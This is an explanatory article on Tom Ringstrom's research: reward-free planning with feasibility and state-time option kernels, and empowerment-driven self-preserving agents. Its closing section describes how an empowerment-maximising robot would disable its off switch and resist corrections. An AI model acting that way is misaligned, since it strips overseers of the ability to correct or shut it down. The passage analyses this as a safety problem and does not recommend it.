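# Tom Ringstrom: from a University of Minnesota PhD to research on agency and AI safety

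## Education, career and the question behind the research

Thomas J. (Tom) Ringstrom is a computer scientist who studies how an agent, such as an animal, a robot or a program, plans a course of action that leads to a goal. His field is reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns or computes its behaviour from numerical rewards. The field usually starts from maximising reward, which Ringstrom thinks is a poor foundation for agents that must pursue many goals in sequence. Since 2019 he has published a series of papers that instead use the probability of reaching a goal without breaking a constraint on the way. More recently he has presented this work as a contribution to AI safety.

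### From genetics to a doctorate in Minnesota

According to his website, Ringstrom studied genetics as an undergraduate and became a computer scientist because he wanted to understand "more abstract principles of biological intelligence". He still describes his aim as explaining where the flexibility of animal intelligence comes from, and the agents in his papers get thirsty and can die. His engineering goal is to develop planning algorithms that need no more experience than a person does to master complex environments such as Atari video games.

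He took his doctorate at the University of Minnesota. His main writings date from those years and the two that followed:

- January 2019: *Constraint Satisfaction Propagation*, by Ringstrom and Schrater. Preprint.
- July 2020: *Jump Operator Planning*, by Ringstrom, Hasanbeig and Abate. Preprint, which later took the title *Goal Kernel Planning*.
- November 2022: *Reward is not Necessary*, by Ringstrom alone. Preprint, in four versions up to November 2023.
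- 2023: doctoral dissertation, by Ringstrom alone. University thesis.
- June 2025: *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, by Ringstrom and Schrater. Preprint.

None of the four papers lists a journal or conference that accepted it. The last version of *Constraint Satisfaction Propagation*, from 11 February 2019, includes "ICML", the abbreviation of a leading machine-learning conference, among its keywords, but the conference's typesetting template adds it by default. In 2025 Ringstrom and Schrater wrote that their proofs were under peer review and that they had checked all the results by computation.

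The dissertation shares its main title with the 2022 preprint. Its subtitle covers both hierarchical planning for non-stationary, non-Markovian problems and autonomous agents with intrinsic motivation. A problem is non-stationary if it changes over time, as when a shop closes at six, and non-Markovian if what counts as success depends on what the agent has done before. Intrinsic motivation means that the agent's goals and incentives are not supplied from outside. Ringstrom summarises the thesis as an argument that both long-range planning and intrinsic motivation benefit when the agent stops maximising reward.

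The 2020 preprint lists Ringstrom in Minnesota's Department of Computer Science, which is the best available indication of where he wrote his dissertation. Paul Schrater, his co-author on the first and latest papers, is at the same university. An earlier paper, Srivastava, Kapoor and Schrater's *A cognitive basis for theories of intrinsic motivation*, lists Schrater in the Department of Psychology. Ringstrom and Schrater have clearly worked together for years, but the papers do not identify Schrater as the adviser.

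Alessandro Abate, a co-author in 2020, came from a different tradition, control theory, which he works on at Oxford. In 2019 Ringstrom and Schrater had credited him and his colleagues with the first equation, from 2008, for computing whether a controlled system can reach a target or stay out of danger. Abate also wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) with Dalrymple, Skalse and fourteen others. It is the founding paper of the safety programme to which Ringstrom now sees himself contributing. The shared co-author suggests a connection but does not show who influenced whom.

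### MATS and PIBBSS

Ringstrom's website, in a copy saved in December 2025, has the latest statement of his position. He wrote there that he was "currently participating in the MATS program" and developing algorithms for safe AI, including agents whose decision rule can change after training. MATS trains AI safety researchers. Its co-leader, Ryan Kidd, describes it as a research nonprofit working on AI alignment, transparency and security, with offices in Berkeley and London, and says its fellowships have supported 446 researchers.

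MATS participants do independent research under an established mentor. The first full-scale cohort, in the summer of 2022, had 31 scholars and 7 mentors and ran for five weeks online, then eight weeks in Berkeley, according to *Thomas Larsen*, MATS's profile of a former participant. Scholars in the research phase share an office and housing, according to *Abram Demski*, a mentor's project page on MATS. Ringstrom doesn't name a mentor or say when he participated. If his cohort ran for months, as the first one did, it may well have ended by now.

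PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), now called Principles of Intelligence, also brings outside scientists into AI safety. Ringstrom's reported affiliation with it remains unconfirmed. The organisation supports research on parallels between intelligent behaviour in nature and in machines. Principles of Intelligence's *Connecting scientists* describes two programmes. A three-month summer fellowship pairs about twenty fellows from the sciences of complex systems with AI safety mentors, and an affiliate programme pays established researchers 6,000 to 10,000 dollars a month for six to twelve months. Fellows present their results in public, and PIBBSS (2023) announced an online symposium for that September with half an hour for each fellow. PIBBSS also runs a speaker series, which has hosted the biologist Michael Levin and the roboticist Josh Bongard.

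### The badger that kept getting out

In December 2025 Ringstrom gave the last of six talks in RL Debates, an online seminar series on reinforcement learning. The organisers' summary, SensorimotorAI's *RL Debates 6*, is the plainest account of what motivates his research. He started from the flexibility of animals, using the example of Stoffel, a honey badger in South Africa who became famous for repeatedly escaping from his enclosure by using whatever he could find as a ladder.

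To escape this way, the animal has to find something to climb on, drag it to the wall, prop it up and then climb it. Stoffel gets no food for moving a rake. Each step makes sense because of what it lets him do next, and if the keepers take the rake away, he has to work out a new sequence of steps with other objects. How does an animal do this, and what would a machine need in order to do the same?

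Ringstrom answered in the talk that the standard tools of reinforcement learning are not enough. He called the value function, the field's central object, a "scorecard". It compresses everything that may happen, where and when, into one number. A value of 5 can mean a guaranteed reward of 5 or a 50% chance of 10, and an agent that has to be somewhere by nightfall needs to know which. He proposed replacing the value function with a prediction of where and when the agent will end up.

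He also argued that the agent's goals can come from empowerment, a measure of how much control it has over its own future. He gave the example of a traveller who panics after losing a passport. In his account, the panic corresponds to a sudden fall in empowerment, rather than to a negative reward as in the usual account, because the traveller can suddenly no longer travel, attend events or get home. This description of panic is appealing but only an illustration, as the summary includes no measurements comparing people's distress with their empowerment.

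### Reinforcement learning with a thirsty badger

The rest of the theory depends on six concepts, which a much simpler badger example is enough to introduce. This badger lives in a world of three places in a row: a burrow, a path and a lake. It is thirsty, and at each moment it can walk towards the lake or wait. Because the ground is rough, walking takes it one place further with probability 0.8 and leaves it where it is with probability 0.2.

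That is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states (the three places), actions (walk and wait) and the probabilities with which each action changes the state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so how the badger reached the path doesn't matter. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. One policy is to walk in every state. Another is to wait in the burrow and walk on the path, but the badger never drinks if it follows that policy.

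Standard reinforcement learning adds a reward function to rank policies, giving the agent a number for what happens at each step. Suppose the badger receives −1 for every step until it reaches the lake, where the episode ends. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, which here means the fewest steps. The value function, $v$, gives that expected total for each state under the best policy.

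The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, makes it possible to compute the value function without listing every possible journey. It defines the value of one state through the values of the states that can follow:

$$v(x) = \max_a \Big[\, r(x,a) + \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\, v(x') \Big]$$

In this equation, $x$ is the present state, $a$ an action, $r$ the reward, and $P(x' \mid x,a)$ the probability of moving to state $x'$. We calculate the values backwards from the goal, starting with 0 at the lake. Each step gives a reward of −1, and walking fails one time in five. On the path, $v(\text{path}) = -1 + 0.2\,v(\text{path})$, which gives −1.25. In the burrow, $v(\text{burrow}) = -1 + 0.2\,v(\text{burrow}) + 0.8 \times (-1.25)$, which gives −2.5, so the badger needs two and a half steps on average to reach the lake from there. Waiting in the burrow for one turn would lower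 the value to −3.5, so the best policy is to walk.

This works well for one badger with one need, and Ringstrom does not object to it there. He sees a problem when goals depend on each other. The example in Ringstrom and Schrater's 2019 paper is a detective who has to question two witnesses before arresting two suspects. The witnesses leave town in the morning and the suspects in the evening, police can hold a suspect for no longer than a day, and traffic blocks certain roads at certain hours. The detective can question the witnesses in either order and arrest the suspects in either order, so there are four acceptable sequences. A reward for standing at a suspect's door cannot express this task, because being there is valuable only after the interviews.

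The standard remedy is to put the history into the state, so that "at the door, both witnesses questioned" and "at the door, nobody questioned" become different states. This works, but each sub-goal is either done or not done, so $n$ of them give $2^n$ possible records, and every record needs its own copy of the map. Four sub-goals need 16 copies, and twenty need more than a million. If one of the goals changes, the old values may be useless. The objection to reward in these papers is therefore mainly about computation and reuse. A reward function can describe the detective's problem, but only on a state space that soon becomes too large to solve.

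This puts Ringstrom at odds with the reward hypothesis, the widely discussed idea that all of what we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. In their 2025 paper, Ringstrom and Schrater call the hypothesis "a barrier to progress" for problems with many interacting variables. They point to adventure games such as *The Legend of Zelda*, where the right action depends on the time, past events and a long inventory. They write that even with a perfect model of such a game, no one knows how to break its value function into smaller pieces that fit back together. Their running example is again a honey badger, but its task is harder than the one above. It must bring honey and flowers to a friend beyond a mountain range, find a key that opens the pass, and drink at a lake often enough to stay alive.

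It is more natural to plan such a trip in units like "go and drink" and "fetch the key" than one footstep at a time. In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh set out the options framework, which formalizes such units in reinforcement learning. An option is a pair $\langle \pi, \beta \rangle$, where $\pi$ is a policy for one sub-goal and $\beta(x)$ is the probability of stopping in state $x$. For the thirsty badger, $\pi$ is "walk", and $\beta$ is 1 at the lake and 0 elsewhere. When the option stops, a higher-level policy chooses the next one.

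In *Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models*, Silver and Ciosek (2012) extended the Bellman equation so that a planner can build options out of other options and jump from one state directly to a distant one. Ringstrom and Schrater place their own work in this line of research. But knowing that the trip to the lake is worth −2.5 does little to help their badger decide whether to fetch the key first. The badger grows thirstier with every step, so it needs to know how likely it is to arrive, where the option will leave it, and how many steps that will take.

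## How an agent can plan without a reward function

Ringstrom and Schrater calculate how likely the badger is to arrive, and where and when, by replacing the Bellman equation for value with four Option Kernel Bellman Equations (OKBEs). The OKBEs need a model of the world, a goal and a constraint, but no reward. Solving them gives an option and a forecast of how it will end.

### Goals, constraints and feasibility

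Two functions take the place of the reward. The goal function $f_g(x,a)$ is the probability that the agent achieves the goal by taking action $a$ in state $x$. The constraint function $f_c(x,a)$ is the probability that it breaks no constraint there, so a value of 1 marks open ground and 0 marks a forbidden state. Two products of these do most of the work:

$$f_1 = f_g\, f_c \qquad\qquad f_2 = (1-f_g)\, f_c$$

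The first, $f_1$, is the probability that the agent succeeds now and breaks nothing. The second, $f_2$, is the probability that it has neither succeeded nor failed and can carry on. Feasibility, written $\kappa$, is the probability of eventually reaching the goal without breaking a constraint on the way:

$$\kappa(x) = \max_a \Big[\, f_1(x,a) + f_2(x,a) \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\, \kappa(x') \Big]$$

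The first equation covers both ways the agent can succeed, either now or later from wherever its action takes it. If several actions share the highest feasibility, the agent uses a second equation to choose the one with the shortest expected time to success.

A computer solves this by setting $\kappa$ to zero everywhere and applying the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. Starting from zero ensures that a state's feasibility rises only if a path leads from it to the goal. If the calculation instead started with 0.5 on every square of an island with no path to the goal, each update would copy 0.5 from one square to the next, and the wrong answer would never be corrected.

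### A risky shortcut and a safe detour

Suppose an agent can reach its goal in two ways. The shortcut takes one step and succeeds with probability 0.8. If it fails, the agent lands in a forbidden state. The detour takes two steps and always succeeds. The shortcut's feasibility is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$ and the detour's is 1, so the agent takes the detour.

A standard agent would instead receive a reward of 1 at the goal. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards by multiplying them by a fixed factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.7, the shortcut is worth $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$ and the detour $0.7^2 = 0.49$, so the agent takes the risky shortcut. With a factor of 0.9, the values are 0.72 and 0.81, so it takes the detour. The preference switches at 0.8. A penalty for the forbidden state could also make the agent take the detour, but with a factor of 0.7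 the penalty would have to be larger than 0.5. Either method can produce the safe behaviour, but the designer has to find the right numbers, which will be different on another map.

An agent that maximises feasibility would accept a detour of a thousand steps to raise its chance of success from 0.99 to 1, and Ringstrom and Schrater acknowledge that their equations encourage overly cautious policies. The same rule can also make an agent reckless. Never reaching the goal counts as a failure just as much as breaking a constraint does, so standing still forever has a feasibility of zero. If the only path to the goal succeeds one time in a hundred and ends in a forbidden state the other ninety-nine, the agent will take it.

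### Forecasting where and when an option ends

The other two OKBEs produce the forecast. The success kernel, $\eta^+(x_f, t_f \mid x)$, is the probability that an agent starting in $x$ achieves the goal in state $x_f$ after $t_f$ steps. The failure kernel, $\eta^-$, does the same for failures. Both use the same backward step, in which $a$ is the action the option takes in $x$:

$$\eta^+(x_f, t_f \mid x) = f_2(x,a) \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\, \eta^+(x_f, t_f - 1 \mid x')$$

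To succeed in five steps, the agent must continue to the next state and succeed in four steps from there. If it enters a state from which it can't reach the goal, the option stops immediately, which also counts as a failure. Every attempt therefore ends in success or failure, so the success probabilities add up to $\kappa$ and the failure probabilities to $1-\kappa$. The success and failure kernels together form the state-time option kernel (STOK).

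For the thirsty badger, whose steps fail one time in five, the STOK from the burrow gives a probability of 0.64 of reaching the lake in exactly two steps, 0.256 in three and about 0.077 in four. The average is the two and a half steps found earlier. Suppose the badger has three units of water, loses one with every step and dies at zero. It then has to arrive in two steps, so its chance of survival is only 0.64, even though the average suggests it would arrive in time.

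STOKs also chain together. If the first option ends in state $y$ after $s$ steps, the second starts there with the remaining time:

$$\eta_{12}(x_f, t \mid x) = \sum_{y,\,s} \eta_2(x_f,\, t-s \mid y)\; \eta_1(y, s \mid x)$$

This is the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation, a standard rule for combining the stages of a random process. If the agent on the detour continues with a second option that takes three steps and succeeds with probability 0.9, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.9, at step five. An agent that loses one unit of water per step and dies at zero can complete the chain if it starts with six units, because it arrives with one left. If it starts with four, it dies at step four.

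If the agent starts with five units, taking the detour now kills it just as it arrives. The shortcut has a probability of $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ of getting it there at step four with one unit left. A planner whose library holds only the most feasible option for each goal will miss the shortcut, because it discarded that option when it solved the first goal in isolation. Handling this case calls for sets of options calibrated to different levels of risk, which Ringstrom and Schrater say they are working on.

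### Linking position, thirst and keys

Water is a second system with its own states, and the badger's errands are a third. Ringstrom and Schrater describe each system with its own transition kernel, a table of how its states change, and connect the tables with an affordance function. This function, $F(\alpha \mid x, a)$, is the probability that an action $a$ at place $x$ triggers a change $\alpha$ in another system. Drinking at the lake triggers "hydrate" in the water system. Picking up the key flips one bit in a list of finished errands. Nearly everywhere else, an action only makes the badger a little thirstier and doesn't change the list. The other systems can also affect how the badger moves. Once the key's bit is 1, the movement table switches to a version in which the mountain door is open.

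A map of 100 places, 20 levels of water and three errands, each done or not done, gives $100 \times 20 \times 2^3 = 16{,}000$ combined states. A single table of the transitions between them would need 256 million entries for each action, while three separate tables need about 10,500 altogether. Adding another system would multiply the size of the single table but would require only one more separate table.

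Small tables help only if the agent can plan without joining them up again. The central theorem of the 2025 paper shows when it can. If nothing in the other systems cuts the trip short, then

$$\eta(x_f, z_f, t \mid x, z) = \eta(x_f, t \mid x)\, \prod_k \rho_k(z_f^k \mid z^k, t)$$

where $z^k$ is the state of the $k$-th other system and $\rho_k$ predicts its state after $t$ steps. Time is all that connects them. To know how thirsty the badger will be at the door, it is enough to know how long the walk takes, whichever way it went. If the badger might die on the way, a further term gives the probability that the first such event, in any of the systems, happens at time $t$.

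The theorem holds only if the agent's actions affect the other systems in one uniform way while an option runs. Ringstrom and Schrater arrange this by dividing the world into regions within which the background effects are the same, and by treating every other goal as an obstacle during the current option. For example, a badger on its way to the key walks around the flowers.

The agent then plans by tree search. It tries sequences of options, uses the STOKs to jump from the start of each option to its end, and drops any sequence that has become impossible. A second theorem lets it drop some sequences early. If a task is impossible even when the agent can complete errands at will, it is also impossible in the full world, where the agent must walk to each one. The agent can solve this simplified problem once and reuse the answer on any map.

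### What the demonstrations show

The longest demonstration is the badger's delivery to its friend. A sleeping bear guards the key, so the badger must fetch the key before picking up anything that smells. It must also drink along the way. Each step goes in the intended direction 95% of the time. The best plan succeeds with probability 0.3 and breaks a constraint with probability 0.7.

A figure of 0.3 is low for an optimal plan. One likely reason is that the badger commits to the whole sequence of options at the start. It can correct a stray step within an option, but it can't decide to go back to the lake after an unlucky stretch. A badger that could replan might do better, but Ringstrom and Schrater leave such adaptive plans to future work.

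Another demonstration involves a repetitive task. A driver earns a dollar by collecting passengers from two hotels and taking them to the airport, and needs ten dollars to get into a bar. Each fare takes three options and getting into the bar takes two more, so the full plan has 32 steps. If the agent treats a whole fare as one abstract action, the plan shrinks to 12 steps. For the ten fares alone, the number of possible sequences falls from $3^{30}$, about 206 trillion, to $4^{10}$, about a million. These figures count the sequences a search could face and are not measurements of a search.

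In a third example, the agent overheats if it walks straight to its goal through a hot region. It finds a plan of three options that takes it into a cold region first, then back into the heat closer to the goal. The test of early pruning is much smaller. It uses a task with three goals, and the pruning saves two steps of the search.

These demonstrations all use small grid worlds with rules written by hand. Ringstrom and Schrater give no running times and no results for a competing planner. They write that a direct comparison is "tricky" because reward-based Bellman equations cannot solve such problems efficiently. The demonstrations show that the method works as described, but they give little evidence of how large a problem it can handle.

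### The earlier work on Boolean tasks

Ringstrom, Abate and Mohammadhosein Hasanbeig, then Abate's colleague at Oxford, give running times in their 2020 paper. It deals with Boolean tasks, which are like the detective's but without deadlines. For instance, the agent must collect an axe before it chops wood, and must also fetch water at some point.

The method builds on Emo Todorov's linearly solvable MDPs, a debt that Ringstrom also acknowledges on his website. In Todorov's version the agent has no list of actions. It starts from the way the world would drift if left alone and pays a cost for pushing the probabilities away from that. This makes the mathematics much easier. If $v$ is the expected total cost from each state, the substitution $z = e^{-v}$ turns the Bellman equation into a linear one,

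$$z = QPz$$

where $P$ holds the drift and $Q$ the costs of the states. The solution is an eigenvector, which standard software finds quickly.

Ringstrom and colleagues put actions back into this scheme and used it twice. At the lower level, they used it to find the shortest path to each sub-goal. A "jump operator" then reduces each path to its two ends, and at the upper level they used the same linear method to choose which path to follow next. The upper level includes only the locations of sub-goals, so with nine sub-goals its matrix has $2^9 \times 9^2 = 41{,}472$ rows whether the map has 400 squares or 3,600. The usual approach would involve about 205,000 combined states on the smaller map and 1.8 million on the larger.

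In experiments on grids from 15 by 15 to 60 by 60, the size of the map made little difference to the new method's running time but slowed standard value iteration considerably. On a 20-by-20 grid with nine sub-goals, once the agent had computed its library of paths, it solved each new arrangement of the sub-goals in about two thousandths of a second. If a new map adds the same amount to every distance between sub-goals, the old solution is still optimal, so the agent doesn't need to solve the problem again. The new method's running time still grows exponentially with the number of sub-goals, as it does for value iteration.

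The 2020 method still relies on reward, because it minimises costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. It is linear only if the outcome of every action is certain. Unlike the later STOK, its jump operator also leaves out how long a jump takes, so it could not be used to predict whether the badger's water would last.

### Is feasibility reward under another name?

The feasibility equation is a value equation if $f_1$ is treated as the reward and $f_2$ as a discount that varies with state and action. Ringstrom and Schrater cite Martha White's 2017 work on task specification in reinforcement learning for this kind of continuation function. In the route example, a reward of 1 at the goal with no discounting gives values of 1 for the detour and 0.8 for the shortcut, which equal their feasibilities. In a finite problem, a discount close enough to 1 also reproduces the preference for shorter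 times, because it ranks policies first by their chance of success and then by speed.

So a reward maximiser can make the same choices, and the 2025 paper contains no counterexample to the reward hypothesis.

One answer makes Ringstrom's "scorecard" complaint precise. You can calculate an option's value up to the point where it ends from its STOK and any list of rewards for the final states, but you generally can't recover the STOK from the value. The exception is a shortest-path problem in which each action has only one possible outcome, because there the value is the length of the path.

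An agent could instead maximise reward first and then work out from the resulting policy where and when it will end up. Ringstrom and Schrater accept that this is possible, but object that it takes two stages for every goal and that the value function is of no further use after the first. This objection is fairly weak, because their own appendix writes the success kernel as a product of powers of the policy's transition matrix, which is essentially the calculation they describe as extra work.

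Their better argument is that no one knows how to assemble the value function of a game like *Zelda* from smaller pieces. STOKs can be combined under the conditions of the theorem, unlike successor representations, which are well-known predictive maps of how often an agent expects to visit each state. Keeping the finishing times reduces the computation because it allows the separate systems to stay separate. Dropping the reward alone would not be enough, since Ringstrom and Schrater say the feasibility equation is just as impractical as the value equation to solve on the full combined space.

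Composition also predates the OKBEs, since *Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models* built options out of other options in 2012. The OKBEs add a forecast that separates success from failure and gives the time of each, along with a theorem on the conditions under which that forecast splits into parts. These additions are a contribution even if $f_1$ is called a reward.

A reward function can also rank tasks that are equally feasible. If the badger has time either to drink or to fetch the key, and is certain to succeed at whichever it chooses, feasibility gives it no reason to prefer one. Ringstrom and Schrater note that an agent could weight its tasks by importance, but that this brings back something like a reward. They propose deriving the weights from empowerment instead.

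### What the method needs

The OKBEs assume that the agent already has a correct model of its world, with a finite list of states and known probabilities. The badger, for example, already knows that lakes contain water. The forecasts are large even on small maps. Stored in full, the success kernel for one goal on a 20-by-20 grid, with up to 100 time steps, has 16 million entries.

Tree search is the other bottleneck, because the number of sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. Ringstrom and Schrater prove that the search will find an optimal plan if the outcome of every action is certain and the library has an option for every combination of place and final action. On a large map, that is far too many options to search. A much smaller library, with options only for the places where something happens, is enough if the other systems don't change between events. The guarantee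 for this smaller library does not cover the badger's problem, because thirst, unlike a list of errands, changes between events.

To apply any of this to a video game or a robot, a system would have to learn the separate tables from raw experience. Ringstrom and Schrater suggest training neural networks so that their internal states follow the same factorisation. On his website in December 2025, Ringstrom predicted that the next wave of advanced AI would come from discrete search through such states. The 2025 paper includes no experiments with neural networks.

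## Empowerment as a source of goals and self-preservation

A planner that can reach many goals still needs a reason to choose one of them. Ringstrom and Schrater complain that nobody can explain where an agent's rewards come from or why they should matter to it, and they accept that the same question applies to the goals and constraints in their own theory. They answer that an agent can determine a goal's worth by using its model of the world to calculate how much control over the future the goal would bring. They measure control with empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005.

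### Measuring control in bits

Empowerment comes from the theory of communication, where the capacity of a channel is the most information a sender can get through it. Here the agent's action is the message, and the state that follows is what arrives at the other end:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

In this formula, $s$ is the present state, $A$ is the action and $S'$ is the later state. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions $p(a)$ over the actions. The agent does not have to follow the distribution that achieves the maximum, which is used only to measure what the agent could do.

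If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. An agent in a locked room with four reachable states has 2 bits. If a key raises that number to 16, the agent has 4 bits, so getting the key is worth 2 bits. The key has this value without anyone assigning it a reward, and it would be worth nothing to an agent whose door is already open.

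Noise lowers empowerment. On the path, the thirsty badger can walk or wait. If walking always worked, that choice would give it 1 bit of control over where it stands next, but walking fails one time in five, so it has only about 0.62 bits. If walking and waiting both led to the same coin toss between path and lake, the badger would have no empowerment, even though its next position would still be uncertain.

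One step is too short a horizon to show why a key matters, so Ringstrom and Schrater use sequences of options as the message. Sequences of individual actions would be too numerous, since an agent with four moves has about a trillion sequences of 20 steps. Three options may cover a hundred steps, and the STOKs already predict where and when each option will end.

They illustrate the difference by calculating how much empowerment a key adds at each square of a small map with a locked door. With a horizon of three single actions, the key adds empowerment only near the door, but with a horizon of three options it does so all over the map. Without the key, the agent can perform only one task, so its empowerment over options is zero.

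### Valence and the lost passport

Ringstrom uses "valence" to mean a gain or loss of empowerment. The key has a valence of +2 bits, and the same calculation gives a negative valence for the lost passport in SensorimotorAI's summary of his December 2025 talk. Suppose a traveller can make any of 16 journeys with the passport and only two without it. Losing it reduces the traveller's empowerment by 3 bits, before anything unpleasant has happened. A traveller who has never lost a passport can still work this out from knowing how borders operate.

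A reward maximiser with the same knowledge would also register a sudden fall in expected value if it had rewards for getting home and attending events. Empowerment removes the need to specify those rewards, but it also leaves out the traveller's wishes. Someone about to leave on a long-planned trip and someone who never intends to travel lose the same 3 bits if they had the same journeys open to them, but they would probably not panic equally.

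### The Self-Preserving Agent

In *Reward is not Necessary*, Ringstrom built the Self-Preserving Agent (SPA) around valence. He offered it as a proof of principle that a flexible system can preserve itself without a reward signal.

SPA has a physiology as well as a position in the world. Each internal need has its own states and dynamics. Some of the states are absorbing "death states", which no action leads out of, and SPA can end up in one if it fails to find and carry out policies that meet its needs. To plan, it solves Operator Bellman Equations, the forerunners of the OKBEs. The solutions predict where and when each policy will end and the condition of SPA's body at that point. SPA calculates the empowerment it would have after each sequence of policies, subtracts its present empowerment, and chooses the sequence with the greatest gain, taking whatever that sequence achieves as its goals.

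Suppose the badger can bring about four outcomes, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment. Gathering flowers would kill it, because the trip takes more steps than it has water for. A dead badger has only one possible future, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so this plan has a valence of −2. Drinking would let it bring about eight outcomes, or 3 bits, for a valence of +1. The badger goes to drink, though nothing in its instructions describes death as bad and there is no penalty for dying.

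This kind of self-preservation has limits because Ringstrom and Schrater's 2025 formula for choosing a plan averages over possible outcomes and counts death as 0 bits, with no further penalty. If a safe plan leaves the badger with 3 bits and a risky one leaves it with 4 when it survives, the badger takes the risky plan if its chance of survival is above 75%.

The link between death and zero empowerment is older than SPA. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) treats zero empowerment as the natural way to represent a system's death. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) reports a simulation in a world of blocks with a stream of lava. The agent calculated its empowerment over sequences of 15 actions but looked only one step ahead when it chose a move. It avoided dying even though dying carried no external penalty. It also picked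 up a block, which gave it more options, and then laid the block across the lava, which gave it still more. The program contained no goal of reaching the other side, though the agent's behavior looked like a plan to get there.

SPA adds bodily needs and a much longer horizon to this older idea. The 2025 simulations support the two halves of the design separately. The simulated agents manage their water or temperature to stay alive while pursuing goals the designers chose. The maps of the key's value show what an agent should care about, but no simulated agent acts on them.

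Ringstrom revised the 2022 preprint three times. The first two versions, dated 20 and 23 November 2022, have the subtitle *How to Create a Compositional Self-Preserving Agent for Life-Long Learning*. Revisions followed on 12 September and 14 November 2023. By the fourth version, the subtitle described the agent as "Modular & Compositional", and the abstract put more weight on hierarchical empowerment, which is measured over whole policies. Ringstrom's claim about reward grew stronger over the same period. In 2022 he had called reward maximisation unnecessary, but in the 2023 workshop paper *Why Open-Ended Agency Should be Formalized on Hierarchical Empowerment-Gain Maximization* he argued that it is insufficient for open-ended agency.

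SPA can support only the weaker claim. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) shows how to turn staying alive into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a specific reward function, so survival, at least, does not require giving up reward.

The treatment of death is also open to challenge. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) criticises a related theory, in which agents try to keep their future as varied as possible and avoid death because nothing varied happens afterwards. The paper calls this plausible only in toy scenarios. A real body breaks down and mixes with its surroundings, which increases the variety of states, so death should attract such an agent. Empowerment avoids this paradox because none of the variety after death depends on the agent's actions. Although the designer doesn't have to tell the agent that death is bad, this works only because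 the designer has already drawn the boundary between agent and world and decided that a dead agent can do nothing. Ringstrom makes that decision when he gives SPA its absorbing states.

### What counts as an agent

Ringstrom and Schrater generalize from examples like the key to define an agent as a system that can interpret what something means for its own structure and act on that as a reason. The badger qualifies because the key's value depends on what this particular badger could do with it. In their view, ordinary reinforcement learning systems do not qualify because they respond to rewards but cannot work out why those rewards matter.

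In the theory, interpreting the key means subtracting one channel capacity from another. A short program can do this for a map of three rooms. Either that program is an agent, and the theory's standard for agency is low, or interpretation involves something that the equations leave out.

Friston and Constant (2026) propose a different minimal definition, in which an agent's actions must be grounded in beliefs and desires, follow coherently from a model of the world, and be traceable to internal states. They also calculate empowerment, using a T-shaped maze, but their agent starts with the built-in preferences that Ringstrom and Schrater want to explain.

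### Which options are worth having?

Empowerment measures how many outcomes an agent can bring about, regardless of their value. A panel of ten light switches has 1,024 settings, so an agent with time to set them all has 10 bits of control, while a door to 16 rooms offers only 4 bits. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes a similar failure, in which the agent stays in a small area because it can switch between many states there.

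SPA's needs offer a partial defence, since a thirsty agent can't stand at the panel forever. Belikov proposes testing much the same remedy, using scarce resources to make staying in such places unsustainable. But the badger could still drink and then go back to the switches. The designer could leave the panel out of the agent's model, but would then have to decide in advance what matters.

Maximising the gain in empowerment, rather than its level, does not provide another defence under Ringstrom and Schrater's formula. The formula subtracts the agent's present empowerment from the empowerment expected at the end of each plan. The present figure is the same for every plan, so subtracting it never changes which plan wins. An agent already at the panel, with nothing better in reach, has no reason to leave until it gets thirsty. The formula would therefore not produce the restlessness that the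 psychologist Alison Gopnik described in a March 2026 seminar. She suggested that children maximise the gain in empowerment and lose interest in a toy once they have mastered it, according to a summary by the seminar's organiser, Hadi, in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*.

The number of bits also depends on the model. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, distinguishes an agent's actual empowerment from the agent's own estimate, which a poor model can distort. For example, a badger whose map shows a lake that has since dried up will count options it doesn't have. Even with an accurate model, the number depends on what counts as an outcome. Ringstrom and Schrater include the finishing time, so an agent that can reach the same spot in either five or six steps gains a bit from the choice of when to arrive.

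In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel (2025) points out that the original definition also fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, and so ignores what an agent could achieve by reacting to events. Options reduce this problem, but their order is still fixed.

Even if the agent had a perfect model and no light switches, its capacity to act would not determine which ends are good. In *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, Catenacci Volpi and Polani note that empowerment involves no external goal, and they combine it with goals that someone specifies from outside. The forum essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* derives curiosity, status-seeking and fun from empowerment, but concedes that organisms with no other value would never mate.

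Ringstrom and Schrater reply that utility functions, the usual alternative, don't explain value either, and that people construct their preferences in context. That is a fair answer to anyone who takes utilities as given, but it doesn't explain why the badger in their own running example would make the delivery to its friend. The trip is dangerous and ends with the badger giving its cargo away. Valence gives it no reason to go unless the friend does something in return that widens the badger's options.

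### An agent that guards its own control

SPA seeks freedom and avoids states that undermine its future control. This is healthy in an animal, but the same rule makes shutdown a death state for a machine with an off switch. If a robot has 3 bits of empowerment, letting its operator switch it off has a valence of −3. Disabling the switch has a valence of 0, so the robot disables it. Milder corrections create the same incentive. Cutting a robot's tools from eight to two, for example, removes 2 bits of empowerment if each tool produces one distinct outcome.

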